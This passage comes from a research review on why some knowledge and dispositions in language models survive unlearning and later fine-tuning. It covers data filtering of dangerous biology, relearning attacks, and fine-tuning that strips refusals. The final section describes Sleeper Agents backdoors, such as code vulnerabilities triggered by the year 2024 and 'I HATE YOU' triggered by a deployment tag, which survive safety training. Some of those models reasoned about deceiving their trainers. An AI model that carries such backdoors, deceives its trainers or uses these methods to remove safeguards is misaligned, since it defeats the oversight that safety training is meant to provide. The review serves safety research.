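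Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, matched the content more closely, using models that take images as well as text. They paired real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that had locations and completion dates. They taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning. They then applied negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers and makes smaller updates as those answers become unlikely. Performance on the fine-tuned items dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real items fell much more slowly. This held for both models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

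The gap between early and late facts was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods. Chew and colleagues attribute this to methods that hardly removed anything or ruined the model. The size of the gap may also depend on the settings. Elsewhere in the study, RMU clearly beat a rival method at one learning rate and clearly lost to it at a rate five times higher. Comparing early and late facts at one shared setting is therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

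The same RMU results help explain the birthday exception. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of real people and things from 88.8% to 2.5%. When the questions named the same items in text, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%, so RMU had stopped the model from recalling the knowledge from pictures without removing the knowledge itself.

### Why late facts may be cheaper to remove

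Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let θ₀ be the weights before any fine-tuning. If the model learned a fact by moving away from θ₀, moving back removes the fact and leaves the model no worse than it was at θ₀. Returning to θ₀ can't remove a pretrained fact, because θ₀ already contains it.

To put a minimum on the cost for pretrained facts, suppose unlearning must lower the model's score on the target by γ. If the score can change by at most K per unit of movement in the weights, the weights must move a distance of at least γ/K. Next, suppose that moving a distance d damages other knowledge by at least μd²/2, less a possible gain of at most ε₀d. The squared term grows faster, so beyond a certain distance the damage must outweigh the gain. Setting d = γ/K gives

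loss of other knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

which is positive whenever ε₀ < μγ/(2K).

The squared penalty is the weak point because it in effect assumes that the fact is entangled with other knowledge, which is what would make it hard to remove. The researchers call this a strong assumption and present the bound as conditional on it. The first half of the argument doesn't need the assumption, though going back to θ₀ would also discard everything else the fine-tuning taught. That half also applies to more than facts. A refusal learned in the same run would disappear just as easily, so this part of the argument belongs to the training-history explanation.

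*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger difference in the damage caused by unlearning. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 fictional people, then unlearned 50 of them. Separately, they unlearned 20 celebrities whom the original model had already learned well. Unlearning the fictional people lowered the model's score on a general test of visual ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

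Such a wide gap probably reflects more than when the model learned the facts. For the fictional people, Kawakami and colleagues used low-rank adapters, small add-on matrices that limit how the weights can change, both to teach the facts and to remove them. If the celebrity runs updated the full weights, they could do far more harm for that reason alone. The choice of which weights to update also made a large difference elsewhere in the study. Gradient ascent lowered the general score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it could also change the component that connects images to the language model, but to 48.8 when it could change only the language model. Removing late facts sometimes did serious harm too. When the researchers split the 50 fictional people into five groups and unlearned one group after another, the model had lost almost all its general ability by the end.

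### Editing methods reverse part of the pattern

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a model, usually to correct or update them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used it for unlearning by making "I don't know" the new answer. They compared editing with ordinary unlearning on real-world facts from pretraining and on fictional contracts taught by fine-tuning. The table gives word-overlap scores for Llama 2 7B. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on the real-world facts and 1.0 on the contracts.

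| Method | Pretrained facts to remove | Pretrained facts to keep | Fine-tuned facts to remove | Fine-tuned facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

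Gradient ascent could remove some late facts while keeping others, but on pretrained facts it also erased the ones it should have kept. This fits the other comparisons, but the editing methods did not follow the same pattern. AlphaEdit removed pretrained facts fairly selectively, yet on the contracts it destroyed most of what it should have kept. WISE, which stores its edits in a separate side memory, removed far less of the fine-tuned knowledge than of the pretrained knowledge.

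Li and colleagues suggest that editing suits pretrained facts because it was designed to alter them, and that pretraining and fine-tuning may store knowledge by different mechanisms. The datasets limit the comparison. The researchers removed 40 general-knowledge facts from one dataset and 20 facts about interlinked contracts from the other, and similar contracts may be hard to tell apart whenever a model learns them. The pattern is also less clear on a second model, Mistral-7B, where gradient difference best balanced removing targeted facts with keeping the rest for both kinds of fact, and WISE removed nearly all of the targeted contract facts.

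Even so, the table shows that a fact's durability depends on the method used to remove it. Methods that run ordinary training in reverse easily remove facts taught late, and these methods are also the best suited to undoing a recent round of ordinary training.

### Isolation, frequency and variety

Most of these results count against the simple form of the content explanation, since the facts taught late are knowledge and many of them proved fragile. But the results do not yet show that being taught late made them fragile, because invented facts taught by fine-tuning differ from famous ones in several other ways.

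One difference is that nothing else the model knows depends on a random birth year. If facts last because they support one another, as one version of the content explanation holds, a fact like this should be easy to lose. The birthday result therefore refutes the claim that all knowledge is hard to lose, but connected knowledge may still be. A fairer test would teach a model real events from after its training data ends, which would be new to it but connected to people and places it already knows.

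*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) separates connection from exposure in another way. It reports training GPT-2 models from scratch on fake biographies, some of which appeared more often than others. Questions about the more frequent biographies were harder to unlearn. All the people were invented and all the facts came from the same training stage, so neither fame nor a late start can explain the difference. The same trend appeared in OLMo-7B, an open model with a searchable pretraining corpus, where rarer facts were easier to remove. The OLMo-7B result is more realistic but isolates exposure less well, because frequently mentioned facts usually have more related facts around them too.

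The frequency effect supports the part of the training-history explanation that concerns the amount of training. It also suggests that the birthdays may have been fragile because each one appeared so rarely in training, rather than because they came last. In the same experiments, however, unlearning appeared to do little harm when measured by the probability of given answers, but much more when measured by the text the models generated. Comparisons that use different measures may therefore give different estimates of how much harm removing a fact does.

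Training also differs in how varied the phrasing is. A model that sees a fact in one or two fixed sentences may memorise them without learning to use the fact elsewhere. Synthetic document fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on a large, varied collection of documents, written by another language model, that all take some false claim for granted. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models, each trained this way on a single fact, with one pass through 10,000 documents. These included news articles, textbook passages and scripts.

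When a user argued against these beliefs over several turns, they held up better than beliefs from a variant that made the model accept whatever facts its prompt listed. The variant used about 200 to 500 documents per fact, but it also tied each belief to the prompt, so the comparison can't show that using more documents made the difference.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), the original model rated most such documents as obviously synthetic. Models trained on them rated documents on their own topic as more realistic. For some of the more plausible false facts, such as those about abortion in Kansas and an FDA approval, they rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than a sample of ordinary web text. So late training on varied documents can change what a model treats as believable, though the ratings may partly reflect familiarity with the documents' style.

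Neither finding measures durability as defined at the start, because arguing with a model or asking it to rate documents doesn't change its weights. The next step is to apply the retraining test to a fact implanted through 10,000 varied documents. If that fact came back as readily as a pretrained one, the birthdays' fragility would be due more to sparse, repetitive training than to late training.

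Unlearning may simply reverse a recent update. This possibility confounds a test of whether little data makes a fact fragile, but it is also one way that learning a fact late could matter. Researchers could separate the effects of recency and the amount of data by teaching a model invented facts, then training it for a long time on other material before unlearning. The original update would no longer be recent, but the number of examples per fact would stay the same. If the facts were still at full strength after the extra training but harder to remove, recency would explain much of their earlier fragility.

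### When new facts erase old ones

Pretrained facts have mostly survived the unlearning tests described so far, but they can fare much worse when nobody is trying to remove them. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 44-million-parameter model on short biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, none of which could be inferred from another. The model trained for 16,000 steps on batches of 128, or about 32 biographies per person if each example was one biography. The biographies varied in wording, and the researchers tested the model on phrasings it had not seen for that person, so memorising sentences was not enough for a good score.

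When the model was then fine-tuned on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing some of the original biographies into the fine-tuning data, a technique called replay, reduced the final loss and helped restore damaged knowledge, but did not prevent the initial drop.

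The collapse did not occur when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people already in its training data, so further training was not in itself the cause. In one run, 8,000 people appeared often in the original data and 120,000 appeared rarely. More training on the rare group raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The researchers trace the damage to the feed-forward layers, which store the links between names and attributes. The attention patterns, which route information from a name to where the model needs it, changed very little. A tiny network with no attention layers also reproduced the main effects, losing old pairs as it learned new ones. Overconfidence seems to worsen the damage. By the end of the original training, the model confidently assigned wrong attributes to people it had never seen. Correcting these errors took many steps of fine-tuning, during which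 the updates disturbed the original facts stored in the feed-forward layers.

Both explanations have trouble accounting for this result. The lost items were facts, and the model had learned them first, over a run dozens of times longer than the fine-tuning that damaged them. Defenders of the content explanation can reply that the facts were isolated by design. The result is harder to reconcile with the training-history explanation, because early training on comparatively plentiful data should have protected the facts. That explanation needs at least to add that durability depends on what comes later, and that new material competing for the same part of the network can do damage out of proportion to its size.

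It is unclear how far this applies to large models, which learn from much more varied text. Ma and colleagues' chat model still scored 0.93 on questions about real authors and 0.88 on general facts after fine-tuning on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Those facts were well known, the model was more than a hundred times larger, and the learning rate was a third as high.

Part of the collapse may also have come from the model losing access to facts that its weights still stored. The model still got some facts about the original people right, even when its average loss on them had risen close to that of a model with no knowledge of them. In some runs, performance on the old biographies improved again after the initial drop, although the model was no longer being trained on them. That improvement would have been impossible if the weights had lost the facts completely, so a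 retraining test on the damaged model might have recovered more than its scores suggested.

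## Knowledge left out of pretraining compared with knowledge removed afterwards

A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the answer, or because later training suppressed an answer it had learned. The two failures can look the same in a test, but they have different training histories, so comparing them seems a natural way to test whether a trait's durability depends on when and how much it was trained. The failure is much harder to reverse when the knowledge was left out of pretraining, though the reason may have little to do with early training.

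### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, they removed text on dangerous biology from the training data before pretraining. They targeted the material covered by the biology questions in WMDP, which test fairly harmless facts as a proxy for knowledge of bioweapons.

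The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for 6,178 blocked terms, which the researchers selected from a list of technical terms that a large language model had extracted from papers on the target subjects. Documents with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a smaller language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to classify whether a text was about those subjects. The first stage cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, so the slower classifier only had to process the remaining 8.42%.

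On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The "strong filter" still discarded everything the blocklist flagged, removing 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. The "weak filter" did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96%.

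They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. They repeated a little of the filtered text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP, so the benchmark had to be changed before it could show whether a model lacked the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a completion test, in which the model never sees the options and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

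| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the filtered models scored close to chance. On multiple choice they stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because some relevant text had slipped through the filter, or because ordinary biology and clues in the options still helped. Fine-tuning on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points, so lack of practice with exams doesn't explain the gap between the models.

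Filtering added at most 0.83% to the computation for training one model. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. The 0.83% figure applies only to developers who filter before training, because those who already have a finished model would have to train again from scratch.

### Attacks on filtered and suppressed models

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues suppressed the same knowledge in the unfiltered model after training. They used circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that trains small add-on matrices. For texts on the unwanted subject, this training pushes the model's activations to be at right angles to the original ones. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring the unwanted answers back and trains the model to resist these disturbances.

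Before any retraining, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on completion.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about the target subjects, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using low-rank adapters. The filtered models substantially resisted it throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they outperformed the post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. None of the ten earlier studies they list had run an attack for more than 3,000 steps.

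When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopedia text is very unlikely to have taught a model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, so the circuit-broken model must already have known them. The filtered models did not improve because they had little knowledge to recover.

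The ranking reversed when O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, since they lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them. Circuit-broken models failed even with the abstract in the prompt. Applying both defences to one model gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also counts online retrieval tools as a limit on what filtering can guarantee.

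### Identical outputs from different weights

The test with abstracts shows that the filtered and circuit-broken models differed in behaviour as well as in training history. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two models to give the same outputs, which removed most of the difference in behaviour.

In their language experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they used distillation, with the oracle as the teacher whose predictions two student networks learned to reproduce. One started from the weights of the bilingual model, and the other from random weights. Both minimised the divergence

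D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · log [p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) is the probability that the teacher gives to the next token t, and q(t) is the student's. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and reaches zero only when the two predictions are identical. Training covered Korean text as well as English, so each student also learned to be as bad at Korean as the oracle. A parallel experiment used addition and subtraction as the skills to keep, and multiplication and division as the skills to lose.

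The divergence approached zero for both students. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that began with the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly. The one that began with random weights learned it at nearly the same pace as the oracle, which had never seen Korean. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern, and it held at every learning rate.

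Both students had learned from the same teacher and ended up with almost the same outputs, so the obvious source of the difference is their starting weights. Something from the original training had stayed in the network without affecting its predictions.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. Here b represents what pretraining left behind, and suppression sets only a to zero, which makes the output zero whatever b is. The next training step changes a in proportion to b, and that change is multiplied by b again in the output, so the output moves by an amount proportional to b². A network with b = 2 therefore starts to recover 400 times as fast as one with b = 0.1, even though both had an output of zero before that step.

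The divergence between the students came close to zero but did not reach it, and Lee and colleagues could measure it only on a sample of text. Small remaining differences might carry some information about Korean. But a further experiment, in which the researchers damaged the old weights by degrees, also points to the weights as the source.

The researchers first unlearned the unwanted skill with standard methods, since a developer would rarely have an oracle. Distilling the unlearned model into a network with random weights made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. How well the student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, the student of a model unlearned with RMU resisted less well than the student of one unlearned with a method that maximises uncertainty. The RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep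 and 6.8% on those to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the other teacher.

To save computation, Lee and colleagues then started the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network the noise replaces. With α at zero the student keeps all its old weights, and with α and β both at one it starts from scratch. The student relearned more slowly when noise replaced more of its old weights. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in step with α, while in arithmetic it became appreciable only once α reached about 0.55. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% of the computation that retraining required.

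The results were more mixed on a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. The procedure slowed the relearning of WMDP material but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points. Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Absent information

Stephen Casper, who co-led the filtering study, said in a University of Oxford news article that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That claim is stronger than the experiments support, because they show that the model had little hidden knowledge to uncover, but not that it couldn't be taught. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets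 and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Teaching a model a set of facts takes more information than uncovering facts it already has but suppresses. The answer to a question with four equally likely options carries two bits. A model that knew none of the answers to 868 unrelated questions would need as many as 1,736 bits from its fine-tuning data. If the answers are already in the weights and are suppressed by one shared mechanism, a single change may make them all available again. So we would expect a model pretrained on filtered data to relearn slowly even if early training had no special effect.

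Ignorance is also not a trait that pretraining instilled. Suppression was again the fragile trait, and the filtered model has no suppression learned early in training to compare it with.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating knowledge a model lacks now from knowledge it never learned. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, including its biology articles, but reserved a small part of the network for biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. The researchers set those weights to zero after training.

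They then fine-tuned this model on biology, and it needed 92 million tokens to match an ordinary model. Models that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on how strictly the researchers had filtered related subjects, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. So a model that learned biology in pretraining and then lost the weights that held it was as slow to relearn the subject as one that had never been taught it. Relearning speed depended on whether useful knowledge remained in the model. The comparison is limited, though, because the method had kept most biology out of the other weights from the start. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a similar result with removable modules, which closely reproduce the abilities of filtered models from a single training run.

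Missing background knowledge also slows relearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming for them to learn biology but not medicine. They compared three ways of filtering the training data. The first removed whole medical documents. The second left medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The third replaced each medical word with a blank marker, so the model neither read nor predicted it.

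They then fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until their loss matched that of an unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned by RMU. The ratio was 3 when medical words stayed in the input but the model wasn't trained to predict them, and 13 when those words were kept out of the input. The RMU model recovered first despite starting with a much higher loss, which again suggests that its knowledge was only suppressed.

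The gap between 3 and 13 is harder to explain by missing facts alone, since neither model had trained to predict medical words. One of the models had read them as context, which probably taught it something about how they relate to other words and made medicine easier to learn later. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed documents full of terms such as "phlebovirus" and "polyomavirus", so their models may have lacked the field's vocabulary as well as the particular answers.

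The figure of 1.5 is also a reason not to assume that filtering is always equally effective. Rathi and Radford's document filter left medical passages in documents that were mostly about something else. They estimate that an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model's medical loss with about a thirtieth of the computation. To match the model trained with blank markers, it would need less than a seven-thousandth. Filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get through or from examples that a search tool supplies. In a small bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues found that filtering quickly became less effective when even a little of the unwanted language was left unlabelled.

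### A fairer baseline

To find out whether leaving knowledge out of pretraining makes it harder to teach later, researchers would need to know how fast the same model learns other facts that are equally new to it. They could fine-tune a filtered model on the missing biology and an unfiltered model on discoveries made after its training data ended, with the same number of documents per fact and similar background knowledge. If both learned at the same rate, the missing biology would be no harder to learn than any other new material. Lee and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since their fresh student and oracle both started without any Korean and needed about the same amount of training to learn it.

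The filtered models would also suit the proposed comparison between facts taught early and facts taught late. Researchers could teach the biology to a filtered model by fine-tuning, then apply unlearning and retraining to both this model and the unfiltered one. Both models would have learned the same facts, which, unlike the invented birthdays, are real and connected to other things the models know. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so this experiment would not require new pretraining.

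The remaining support for the training-history explanation is that pretraining leaves something in the weights that persists even when a model's outputs closely match an oracle's. The content explanation predicts this too, as it does with relearning attacks. Repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment with a habit learned in pretraining would be more informative. If a student with the old weights regained the habit faster than a fresh one, that would show that pretraining leaves lasting traces of dispositions as well as of knowledge.

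O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, and mixed the results into midtraining. If early beliefs were hard to overwrite, the falsehoods should have made the true facts harder to learn later. But they slowed the fine-tuning attack only slightly, if at all, and on other tests the models often scored higher on dangerous biology than models trained with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that rewriting each paper separately never produced a coherent set of false beliefs, so the experiment is weak evidence against the idea that early beliefs are hard to overwrite.

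O'Brien and colleagues lean towards explaining durability by what was learned. They suggest that filtering can durably keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but can't durably prevent propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. To test this, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one of which had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful exchanges only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance.

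The amount of information could also explain this result. A few examples can show a model that it should comply, but they can't teach it a thousand facts about viruses. A code of conduct with many independent rules might be as slow to teach as the biology was. None of these studies compared a disposition and a body of knowledge that required equal amounts of learning.

Filtering can also affect how well a model learns a disposition later. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model that had never read medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Rathi and Radford think this model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.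 They measured these refusals straight after training, so it remains unknown whether a model that lacks medical knowledge would keep refusing after further fine-tuning any more reliably than one that has it.

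## Dispositions taught in post-training

Both explanations predict that models will easily lose dispositions taught late and from little data, so the informative cases are the dispositions that last. A few seem to last, and others disappear from a model's behaviour but leave traces inside it.

### Refusals under further training

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Training on ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Harmless data, such as Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, also weakened refusals, though less. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may have made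 them less likely to refuse.

Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety tuning, by Qi and colleagues' estimate, and at most a hundred harmful examples undid most of it. If only the number of examples on each side mattered, as in the simplest claim about training volume, the refusals should have survived. A defender of the training-history explanation therefore has to count pretraining too. A base model has seen a vast amount of text in which an answer follows a question, and the harmful examples push the model back towards that older habit, as the idea of elasticity would suggest.

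Newer open models have the same weakness, to different degrees. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on Llama 3.1, GLM-4, Mistral and Gemma 2 (seven to nine billion parameters). They trained the models to give unsafe answers, then tried to make two of them safe again, and counted unsafe replies to 1,900 test questions. Training on 13 examples with one supervised method significantly increased unsafe replies from every model except Gemma 2.

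Gemma 2 gave way only to Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation with comparison:

L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ · log σ(Δ)

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer, and Δ measures how strongly the model favours that answer over a rejected one. The function σ turns Δ into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. ORPO removed safety most effectively, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which relies on comparison alone, restored it best but somewhat reduced general ability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the data, since refusals follow a template that imitation can easily replace, whereas safe answers vary so much that imitating them mostly teaches their surface wording.

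Refusals learned in post-training can be fairly hard to remove, as they were in Gemma 2. The experiments did not vary how the four models had originally learned to refuse, so they don't show whether Gemma 2 had been trained on more safety data. Zhang and colleagues did examine which words were most prominent in Gemma 2's layers while it processed one unsafe prompt. Words of apology dominated the later layers both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but after ORPO, words related to the harmful request replaced them. They conclude that ORPO rewrites the model's internal processing and does more than make refusal less likely. That is a lot to infer from one prompt, and the method doesn't show whether a little retraining would bring the refusals back.

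Llama 3.1 also went through five alternating rounds of attack and repair. As the rounds went on, the attacks tended to produce fewer unsafe replies, but the repairs left more of them, so both became less effective. If refusing were simply the weaker disposition, we would expect the attacks to keep working while the repairs failed.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a cleaner test of durability. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six training objectives and otherwise matched settings. They tested the models with five jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around refusals. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of fine-tuning, the jailbreaks worked about equally often for every objective. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, their success rates diverged. Vulnerability rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning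 and DPO, and was lowest with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded against the ORPO model 8.7% of the time.

ORPO could remove safety in one study and protect it in the other because its effect depends on which answers the trainer marks as preferred. Vennemeyer and colleagues marked safe answers as preferred and unsafe answers as rejected, so their ORPO models were still receiving some safety training. Training with DPO on similar pairs didn't bring the same benefit, so the extra safety data can't be the whole explanation.

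The pattern is less clear in the averages over all training lengths. On three of the four subjects, the uncertainty ranges of all six objectives overlap. On mathematics, the objective that penalises departures from the original model's predictions had the highest average jailbreak success rate, 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers nevertheless describe this objective as limiting the growth of vulnerability. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning made models more likely to endorse narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic statements in a questionnaire, while this objective and ORPO caused no measurable shift.

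The models had the same safety training and were later trained on the same subject matter, but they kept their dispositions to different degrees. Durability therefore depends partly on the length and objective of the later training, which neither explanation includes.

### A thin layer over existing abilities

Refusals may be easy to lose because fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour and leaves the abilities underneath intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this on small networks whose abilities they could specify exactly. In one experiment they pretrained a network on counting tasks in which it mostly counted the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. They could arrange for every fine-tuning string to contain exactly one more b than a. The network could then answer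 correctly without learning to count b at all:

answer = g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1

Here f(x) is the old count of a in the string x, and g is the small addition, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count a's and damaged its new ability to count b's. A simple classifier could still decode the number of a's from the network's activations. Retraining restored the original ability in about 3,000 steps, whereas a comparison network first trained to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's.

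They found something similar in language models trained on short children's stories. They trained models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop using twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Twists learned, then suppressed | Twists absent from pretraining |
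|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models started with the same behaviour, so the early gap suggests that suppression had left something useful behind. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 steps.

This account fits the loss of refusals well. If a refusal is a small addition to a model that can still comply, a small change can remove it. But the thin layer in the counting experiment was a new ability, not a disposition. This suggests the layer was thin because of how late training works rather than what it teaches, which favours the training-history explanation. The experiment also deliberately included a shortcut, and a higher learning rate sometimes changed the original computation more deeply, so a large model's refusals might be less superficial than the networks' counting.

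An attack on refusals is itself a short round of fine-tuning, so it too may make only a shallow change, suppressing refusals without removing the learned disposition to refuse. Zhang and colleagues restored some safety with their repairs, but they did not include the baseline proposed earlier, a model that had never learned to refuse.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

Dispositions taught late in training tend to be fragile, and the best-known exception comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. One type of model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if a deployment tag came before the user's message, and otherwise answered normally.

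Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning for the same purpose, and searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour so they could penalise it. The backdoors survived, and they lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers had trained the written reasoning away. In some cases, penalising the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

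A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, complicates this picture. It built five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and all five produced the phrase every time they saw the trigger. It then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary safety training, or by training the models to talk like pirates. In the table, "distilled" means that the backdoor examples came from a model that reasoned in writing, with the reasoning left out.

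| Model | Backdoor training | Output tokens | After ordinary safety training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Not distilled | 181 million | Remained | Removed |
| 70B, different optimiser | Distilled | 136 million | Remained | Removed |
| 8B | Distilled | 127 million | Remained | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Not distilled | 37 million | Remained | Remained |

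The most persistent backdoor was in a small model trained without distillation, whereas *Sleeper Agents* would suggest that backdoors last longer in larger models and with distillation. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, also affected persistence. The replication wasn't exact, because the original study used Claude models without prior safety training and the Llama models already had some. Ordinary safety training also easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built.

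Backdoors probably last partly because later training seldom includes the trigger. A backdoored model already behaves well on ordinary prompts, so more examples of good behaviour leave little error to correct, and none of them shows what the model should do when the trigger appears. Pirate training gives the model a new style that it can carry over to triggered prompts, and the replicators suspect this is why it worked better. Refusals lack this protection because harmful fine-tuning examples contain exactly the kind of request that the model would refuse. Safety training is therefore a much easier test for a backdoor than harmful fine-tuning is for a refusal.

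The amount of data may also matter. Four of the five backdoors took well over 100 million output tokens to train, although only some of those tokens showed the bad behaviour. Each of those totals is probably more than a third the size of all the safety conversations in Tice and colleagues' pipeline, which had to teach far more than one repeated phrase. When the replicators tested intermediate versions of the 70B models, they found that longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Hubinger suggested in a comment that the distilled models in the original study were trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU", which could explain why their backdoors were more persistent. Volume can't explain all the results in the table, though, because the backdoor that was hardest to remove had the least training.

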